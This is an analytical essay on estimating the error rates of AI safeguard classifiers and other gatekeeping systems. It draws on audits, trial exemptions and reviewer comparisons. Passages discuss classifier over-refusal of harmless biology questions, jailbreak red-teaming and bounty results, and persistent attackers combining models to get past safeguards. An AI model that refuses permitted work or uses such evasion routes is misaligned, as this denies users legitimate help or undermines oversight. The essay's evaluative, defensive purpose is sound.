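Fable 5 itself refused 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, but at launch the classifiers in front of it stopped nearly every question about biology. In its June system card, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for the model. That was true of the model in the areas tested, but it would have given a biologist the wrong idea of the product. Regulators should ask for tests of the whole system that users get.

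The table measures one trade-off well. For Fable 5.1, the claude.ai instructions lowered the failure rate on harmful requests by nearly 5 percentage points and raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 0.34 points. That trade-off looks good on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but worse when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million real requests were dangerous, the same changes would stop about 5 more dangerous requests and refuse about 3,400 more harmless ones, or about 700 for each additional dangerous request stopped. The real number of wrongful refusals is probably lower, because most everyday requests are much less sensitive than the ones in the test. The benefit may also be smaller, because Anthropic grades responses to the harmful requests strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures had discouraged the user.

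### When the reference standard is another classifier

Some tests use real traffic, which solves the problem that invented requests may not resemble real ones, but then somebody has to decide which conversations were dangerous. When there are millions of conversations, another AI system usually decides. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude judge the safety of each of its own conversations just after replying. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

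The 78% measures agreement between two AI systems. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those, then self-assessment catches at least 62% of all harmful conversations. It could catch up to 82% if it also catches the fifth that the stronger classifier missed. It may catch a few of these, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. A test that took the stronger classifier as the truth would count such discoveries as false positives. Experts could read a sample of the conversations on which the two systems disagree to determine which was right, but this would not reveal harmful conversations that both had missed.

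The way test cases are selected can cause a similar problem. To test Fable 5.1 on vulnerability research, Anthropic sampled traffic that had been picked out by its monitoring probes, which read a model's internal activity. The first stage of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards is also a probe. If it misses the same disguised requests as the monitoring probes, those requests never enter the test, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

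### What expert attackers can show

Attackers change their requests until something works, so developers also hire experts to try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic reports that before Fable 5's launch, one outside partner sent the model harmful cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. That is a good result against known attacks, but a developer can train its classifiers on public jailbreaks. Likewise, the success rate of over 99% for June's new cybersecurity classifier applies only to the technique Anthropic built it to stop.

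A pass rate for single attempts also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Whoever succeeds can reuse the method or sell it. Suppose ordinary users send 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the safeguard misses 1% of those, while a group with a method that works 90% of the time sends the other 100. The safeguard misses 9 requests from the first group and 90 from the second, so its false negative rate is about 10%, ten times the rate measured with single attempts. The true rate depends on how many attackers have a working method, which no test of the safeguard can measure.

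Failing to find a jailbreak is also evidence, but it is limited by the effort spent. In a public bounty run by Anthropic, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one for every 330 hours of similar work. Ten people working full time for a year would spend about 18,000 hours, so the bounty result is compatible with a well-funded team finding dozens. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

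It isn't always clear what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic reports that testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. They never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a weaker model. Anthropic's policy allows the answers Fable 5.1 gave in those sessions, so the number of misses is zero if we count forbidden answers and four if we count finished attacks. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. It could test this by giving the same tasks and the same amount of time to people who have only the weaker models.

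Attack tests are better suited to comparing safeguards than to estimating a false negative rate. Anthropic has an automated attacker that makes up to 400 calls to a model and adjusts its approach after each block. It did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The attacker and the tasks were the same, so this is fair evidence that reducing false positives didn't noticeably weaken the safeguards against this kind of attack.

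Tests like these can also measure how long an attack takes. Anthropic's stated aim is to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. A regulator can check the time required by recording how many hours each tester takes to succeed. Many testers will give up first, but the survival analysis that Gross and his colleagues applied to death sentences can allow for that. It estimates the share of testers who would break the safeguards within 10, 100 or 1,000 hours if none of them stopped early. This estimate would understate the risk if the testers who gave up were the ones closest to succeeding, or if real attackers were more skilled than the testers.

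## Random audits, trial exemptions and differences between reviewers

Tests with known answers cover the requests testers thought of, but a regime's error rates depend on the requests people send. To learn about errors on real requests, a regulator can have experts re-examine a random sample of past decisions, lift a restriction for a few users and watch what they do, or compare officials who received similar cases and decided them differently.

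### Random audits

An audit requires a complete log of decisions, a written definition of "dangerous", and reviewers who didn't make the original decisions. The auditor draws one random sample from the restricted cases and another from the allowed ones, mixes them, and hides the original decisions so that reviewers don't defer to them. If reviewers find that 10% of the restricted sample is harmless, about 10% of all restrictions were wrongful. The auditor estimates missed dangers from the allowed sample in the same way, then calculates both error rates from the two estimates. The Medicare Advantage audit sampled only refusals, so it couldn't show how often insurers approved care they should have refused.

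Companies already estimate some of these rates themselves. Users of some recent Claude models pay for certain requests that the safeguards stop before the model has answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says these requests fall in the categories with the lowest false positive rates, such as biology, but doesn't give the rates. An outside audit could check whether those categories do have the lowest rates.

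For 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample of

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the share the auditor expects to find and d is the acceptable error on either side. If about 3% of bans are wrongful and the regulator wants to know the figure to within 1 percentage point, n is about 1,120. The total number of bans hardly matters. A sample of 1,120 works about as well for 11 million bans as for 50,000.

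Estimating how many dangerous requests were missed requires far larger samples. In the million-request example, 5 of the 989,906 allowed requests were dangerous. According to the formula, estimating that share to within half of its value would require a sample of about 3 million requests, three times as many as were allowed. Adjusting for the log's limited size reduces this to about 750,000, still three-quarters of the allowed requests.

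#### Sampling suspicious cases more heavily

Auditors can find more misses by focusing on the requests most likely to be misses, as Pinterest does when it samples posts with high risk scores. If the classifier's scores follow the bell curves used earlier, about 4 of the 5 misses are among the 50,000 allowed requests with the highest scores. Reviewing all 50,000 would find those 4, whereas reviewing 50,000 requests chosen at random would most likely find none.

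The auditor then has to weight each sampled case by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a request from a group sampled at 1 in 20 stands for 20 requests in the whole log. Without the weights, the suspicious group would make the log look much more dangerous than it is.

Even with weighting, the other 940,000 requests leave the false negative rate uncertain. Suppose the auditor reviews 10,000 of them and finds no misses. By the rule of three, the 940,000 could still contain up to about 280 misses, so the false negative rate could be anywhere from 4% to 75%. If the sample instead included the one miss among the 940,000, weighting would count it as 94 misses, and the estimated false negative rate would jump to about 51%, when the true rate is 5%. Oversampling is a good way to find misses to learn from, but the range for the false negative rate still depends mostly on how many unsuspicious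 requests the auditor reads.

Samples also contain less information when the cases resemble each other. If the auditor takes m requests from each user, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on one user's requests. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.3, the auditor needs 6.7 times as many. Taking one request from each user avoids this, provided that heavy users then receive more weight.

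### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Audit reviewers also make mistakes. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It is the labelling formula from the discussion of platforms, written in medical terms:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that reviewers flag, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that they clear. If reviewers flag 2.5% of a sample, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the true share of dangerous cases is 0.005 / 0.88, or about 0.6%. Of 10,000 cases, about 57 are dangerous, and reviewers flag 51 of them along with 199 harmless ones. The uncorrected figure of 2.5% is therefore more than four times the true share.

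As with platforms' labels, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a great deal. If specificity were 97.5%, the true share would be zero. To measure a specificity of 98% to within a quarter of a percentage point, the auditor would need to slip about 12,000 cases known to be harmless into the reviewers' queue, all as confusing as real ones. The correction also magnifies chance errors, so with a sample of 4,000, the corrected share of 0.6% could be anything from nearly zero to 1.1%.

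Sending only the flagged cases to a second reviewer takes less work. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and makes mistakes independently, they will flag about 46 of the 51 dangerous cases again and only 4 of the 199 harmless ones. Nearly all of the 50 cases flagged twice are then dangerous, but the two reviewers together have missed 11 of the original 57 dangerous cases.

#### When nobody knows the right answer

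The auditor may have no cases with known correct answers to use for measuring sensitivity and specificity. The auditor can still estimate both from repeated independent reviews, for example by having three equally good reviewers each read the same 10,000 cases.

| Reviewers who flag the case | Cases | Dangerous (unknown to the auditor) | Harmless (unknown to the auditor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 738 | 729 | 9 |
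| 2 | 486 | 243 | 243 |
| 1 | 2,214 | 27 | 2,187 |
| None | 6,562 | 1 | 6,561 |

The auditor sees only the "Cases" column. From it, the auditor calculates the chance that one given reviewer flags a case (M₁ = 18%), that two given reviewers both do (M₂ = 9%), and that all three do (M₃ = 7.38%). Then

a = (M₃ − M₁ × M₂) / (M₂ − M₁²) = 1 and b = a × M₁ − M₂ = 0.09.

The solutions of x² − ax + b = 0 are 0.9 and 0.1. If the reviewers do better than guessing, the larger is the sensitivity and the smaller is the share of harmless cases they flag. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of 10%, which is correct. If the reviewers differ in skill, three are still just enough, but two aren't. The eight possible combinations of three reviewers' answers can determine seven unknowns.

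These estimates depend on reviewers making their mistakes independently, and reviewers often don't. Suppose another 250 of the cases were dangerous but so well disguised that reviewers flagged them no more often than harmless ones. The "Cases" column would be the same. The auditor would report that 10% of the cases were dangerous and that reviewers caught 90% of them, when the real figures were 12.5% and 74%.

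Doctors reading scans make this kind of shared mistake. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* reports that three radiologists missed 15, 17 and 9 of the same 55 tuberculosis cases. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been expected to miss fewer than one case in common, but their combined reading missed 5. Combining the readings also caused more false alarms, with a specificity of 53%, compared with 63% to 82% for the individual radiologists.

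Reviewers can also differ widely on identical cases, so an auditor shouldn't apply one reviewer's error rates to another. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians read the same 128 scans. Judged against a radiologist's reading, individual clinicians found 62% to 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly cleared 30% to 89% of the others. Senior doctors did no better than junior ones.

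### Letting some flagged cases through

A trial exemption lifts the restriction for some cases so that the regulator can see what happens, rather than relying on reviewers' opinions of what would have happened, as an audit does.

The payments company Stripe has let a random sample of suspected fraudulent payments through. Manapat explains in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, that Stripe's model scored each payment and blocked those above a threshold. After a year, a retrained version performed much worse, because the old model had blocked most of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from. Letting a random 5% of the flagged payments through solves this, since cardholders will dispute the fraudulent ones and so identify them for the new model.

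In Manapat's invented example, the model scores 1,000,000 payments and flags 100,000. Of the 5,000 it lets through, 4,000 prove fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each stands for 20 payments, so the model flagged about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 legitimate payments. Among the 900,000 payments it didn't flag, 10,000 were fraudulent. It therefore missed 10,000 of 90,000 frauds, a false negative rate of 11%, and flagged 20,000 of 910,000 legitimate payments, a false positive rate of 2.2%. (Stripe now puts the second figure at 0.1% for its fraud system, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.)

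Releasing payments at the same rate regardless of score is wasteful, because a payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing many payments that score just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, then weighting each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release. An analyst can also use these records to test a threshold that the company has never tried, such as blocking only payments that score above 62, by recalculating the weighted totals with that cut-off.

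Very large weights make the estimates unstable. If Stripe released 1 in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each would count as 10,000, and its estimates would jump whenever one entered or left the 90-day window. A fraudster whose card is declined will try again, so the company should release or block all the attempts in a checkout session together. It also has to wait to learn which released payments were fraudulent, since a cardholder may take two months to notice a false charge.

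A lack of reported harm after an exemption is weaker evidence of harmlessness for AI than for payments, because an AI company might never learn whether the request led to harm. If the company releases a flagged request about a software flaw and the user attacks someone, there is no cardholder to send a complaint that identifies the request. The company can watch what the user does next, such as fixing their own code or scanning a stranger's server, but an attacker can take the answer and continue elsewhere.

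The more serious objection is that the experiment deliberately lets dangerous requests through. In the million-request example, exempting a random 5% of the 10,094 flagged requests would release about 500 harmless requests and 5 dangerous ones, doubling the number of dangerous requests that get through. A payments company can budget for the fraud it lets through this way, and Manapat gives $10,000 a month as an example. But nobody can sensibly set an acceptable amount of help with making a pathogen, because one release could do more harm than the experiment could prevent, mostly to people who never agreed to the risk. Expert reviewers could instead read the same 500 or so requests without the model answering any of them.

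### Safer exemptions

#### Near the threshold

A company could exempt only requests that barely trigger the classifier. With the bell-curve scores, a request exactly at the threshold has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 106 for all flagged requests. If the company released 500 requests like this, the chance that any of them was dangerous would be less than one in five. The results would help the company decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but they wouldn't show how many high-scoring requests were harmless. This approach also depends on the scores being right, and a skilled attacker may be able to write a very dangerous request that scores near the threshold.

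The safety margin is a natural place to try this. When Anthropic narrowed its biology margin in August, it could have changed the classifier for a random half of users first. Comparing later misuse bans between the two halves would have given some evidence about missed dangers, though probably only common kinds of misuse.

#### Staged access

A developer can also give a model to a few organisations before widening access. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic extended an earlier programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries before it offered Mythos 5 and its successors to vetted users. These stages are poor experiments because the model changed along with the users. A developer would learn more by keeping the model the same, deciding beforehand what results would stop the expansion, and admitting qualified organisations in random order.

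Giving two groups different safeguards on the same model allows some useful comparisons. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point gap measures some of the performance lost to wrongful restrictions, which regulators need to know as well as the false positive rate. The two differ because a weaker model may still complete a task after a block.

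#### Verified users

Verified-user programmes relax a restriction for people whose identity and work the company has checked. The tiers below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Access tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
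| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for the Red Team tier need proof such as a testing accreditation, along with background checks and secure devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier. By default, Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse.

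Its Life Sciences Verification Program similarly relaxes the biology safeguards for verified research organisations. By August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme it was setting up with the US government. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

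Identity checks alone provide little evidence of what people do once they have access. *Know Your Scientist (2026)*, a proposal based on how banks check their customers, argues that verification can't detect gradual misuse unless use is also monitored, and that monitoring can't show who was responsible unless identities are verified. A programme that does both can grant access and also produce evidence about errors.

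The company could run its standard classifier on verified users' requests and record what it would have blocked, without blocking it. This requires no new exemptions. If the classifier would have blocked 600 of 1,000 requests from authorised penetration testers, its false positive rate for that kind of work is about 60%. This is better evidence than exam questions or complaints, because the requests are real and their purpose is fairly certain.

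Verified users are a poor guide to missed dangers, however, because the company chose them for being unlikely to cause harm. The earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic may turn away an organisation if it can't confirm the organisation's identity, if a government could compel the organisation to share access, or if the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Some organisations will never apply because they lack the paperwork, and attackers have an obvious reason not to apply. If vetting excluded every attacker, the programme would record no misuse even with useless safeguards in place of the usual ones.

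Verified users aren't typical harmless users either. A penetration tester triggers far more blocks than a student, so the 60% can't be applied to the public. The figure also excludes small firms in poorer countries that do the same work but can't prove it, and wrongful restrictions may matter most to them.

A long queue could allow a better-controlled experiment. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. If it reviewed equally qualified applicants in random order, it could compare how many vulnerabilities the early and late groups fixed while the late group waited. The difference would measure how much the restriction hinders legitimate defenders.

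### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Regulators can sometimes learn from exemptions that nobody planned. If officials receive similar cases at random, a lenient official will allow some cases that a strict one would have restricted, and the regulator can see what happens to them. The share of those extra cases that were dangerous is

(lenient official's misses − strict official's misses) / (lenient official's permissions − strict official's permissions).

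Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 applications. The lenient one allows 900, of which 30 prove dangerous, and the strict one allows 800, of which 20 prove dangerous. The 100 extra applications that the lenient official allowed included 10 dangerous ones, so about 90% of the strict official's extra restrictions were wrongful. This comparison can't show how many of the 100 cases that both officials would have restricted were dangerous.

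#### Bail decisions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to test whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions. To get around the selective labels problem, they started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their later behaviour was known. The algorithm picked the riskiest of these to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would have. The researchers then compared crime among the people it left free with crime among those the stricter judge had released.

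In one simulation, using an algorithm instead of judges to decide whom to jail could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Many of the judges' restrictions were therefore probably unnecessary, though this result doesn't come from courts that had adopted the algorithm.

The comparison requires that judges receive similar defendants, and that the people lenient judges release are a fair guide to how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Judges may also have aims the algorithm doesn't share, such as preventing violent crime in particular or treating racial groups equally. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time, which weakens this objection. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans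 make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for assessing a new system using decisions made under the old one. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested these methods on criminal justice data.

#### Pneumonia diagnoses

The simple formula can fail badly when officials differ in skill as well as strictness. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia usually got antibiotics, after which nobody could tell whether they had really had it. The researchers counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within 10 days.

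A radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile did so in 12.3%. A radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates missed pneumonia in 0.2% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile missed it in 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in strictness.

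The formula would then give a negative share of sick patients among the extra diagnoses, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues use this pattern to rank skill. If one radiologist diagnoses more patients and misses more cases than another, the first must be less skilled. The same is true if the first diagnoses 1 percentage point fewer patients but misses 2 points more, because even if all of the second radiologist's extra diagnoses were correct, they would explain only 1 point of the difference in missed cases.

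Random assignment can also reveal differences in false positives, even though nobody can identify an individual one. Because each radiologist's patients are equally likely to be sick,

difference in false positives = difference in diagnosis rates + difference in miss rates,

with everything measured as a share of all patients. A radiologist who diagnoses 3 points more and misses 1 point more must have 4 points more false positives. The method gives only the difference between the two, so both could have many more false positives than this.

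Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes. On average, radiologists treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Given that preference, a less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose more people, just as a company with a weak classifier may need a wider safety margin. Better training would therefore help, but forcing all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could do harm. These estimates depend on a model of how radiologists decide. Patients also weren't assigned perfectly at random, but the main results held in a subset of hospitals where patients' ages were well balanced across radiologists.

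The judges in the bail data may also differ in skill. Chan and colleagues note that the extra crime among defendants released by more lenient judges was about what Kleinberg and colleagues would have expected if those judges had chosen the extra defendants at random.

#### Whether AI decisions are suitable

Appeals against account bans are the most promising place to use differences between reviewers. Anthropic receives hundreds of thousands of appeals every six months, and it could assign them to reviewers at random within each language and type of ban. It can also monitor restored accounts. Suppose lenient reviewers restore 1,500 of 10,000 appealed accounts and Anthropic later bans 90 of those again for serious misuse, while strict reviewers restore 800 of another 10,000 and Anthropic bans 20 again. The 700 extra restorations led to 70 extra repeat bans, so about 90% of the strict reviewers'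 extra refusals look wrongful, though chance could put that estimate anywhere from about 87% to 93%.

How the company checks restored accounts matters, because a user who behaves carefully after getting an account back will count as harmless, even if they were misusing it before. Specialist reviewers could also distort the comparison between reviewers if they choose which appeals to handle or receive the difficult ones. The company should check whether strict reviewers also let through more misuse, which would suggest that reviewers differ in skill as well as strictness.

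Export licences are less suitable. Officials are likely to handle applications by country or technology rather than at random, and an authority may never learn that a buyer passed its chips to a military laboratory. Even with random assignment, there may be too few known diversions to compare officials. If two groups of officials each receive 1,000 applications, approve 900 and 800, and 1% of the approved exports are diverted, the expected numbers of diversions are 9 and 8, but chance alone could move the difference by about 8 either way.

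Decisions on frontier models don't meet the assumptions at all. There are only a few a year, and letting one panel release a model that another would have stopped amounts to a trial exemption with the whole public as test subjects. Two panels could instead rule independently on each model, with neither ruling taking effect on its own. Their disagreements would show how much the decision depends on who makes it, but not which panel was right.

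### Combining the evidence

In practice, a regulator will have to combine several incomplete sources. In an invented example, a company restricts 20,000 accounts in a year and allows 980,000. An account counts as dangerous if its owner seriously misuses the model.

Appeals reveal 200 wrongful restrictions. To look for others, auditors review 1,000 of the 19,000 restrictions that nobody appealed, and judge 120 of them wrongful. On seeded cases, the auditors recognise 90% of wrongful restrictions but also call between 3% and 7% of correct ones wrongful. After the Rogan–Gladen correction for these errors, and allowing for sampling variation, an estimated 3.6% to 12.7% of the unappealed restrictions were wrongful.

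To find dangerous accounts that were wrongly allowed, the auditors sample the riskiest 20,000 allowed accounts more heavily than the other 960,000, and a panel confirms every account they find dangerous. Incident reports add 60 more confirmed misses, including 15 among the accounts that had seemed less risky.

| Evidence | Result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 of 1,000 succeed | 200 wrongful restrictions |
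| Audit of unappealed restrictions | 120 of 1,000 judged wrongful | 700 to 2,400 more wrongful restrictions |
| Audit of the riskiest allowed accounts | 40 of 2,000 dangerous | 280 to 520 missed dangers |
| Audit of the other allowed accounts | 0 of 3,000 dangerous | Up to 960 missed dangers |
| Incidents | 15 traced to the other allowed accounts | At least 15 of those 960 are real |
| False positive rate | 900 to 2,600 of about 980,000 harmless accounts | 0.09% to 0.27% |
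| False negative rate | 295 to 1,480 misses, against 17,400 to 19,100 correct restrictions | 1.5% to 7.8% |

Between 4% and 13% of restrictions are wrongful, well below the overturn rate of 20%. The ranges are based on the assumption that the appeal rulings are correct and that the panel recognises every dangerous account it sees. If the panel recognises only 80% of these accounts, the upper limit on the false negative rate rises from 7.8% to nearly 10%.

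Most of the uncertainty about missed dangers comes from the 3,000 unsuspicious accounts in which the auditors found nothing. The reported incidents could reduce it, since 45 of the 60 came from the riskiest group. If missed dangers in both groups are equally likely to cause a reported incident, the riskiest group contains roughly 62% to 85% of all the misses, and the false negative rate is between 1.7% and 4.6%. But misuse by people who seem harmless may be the least likely to be reported. Reviewing another 6,000 unsuspicious accounts would avoid the assumption of equal reporting. It would lower the upper limit to 4.6% if the auditors still found nothing, or to about 5.6% if they found one dangerous account.
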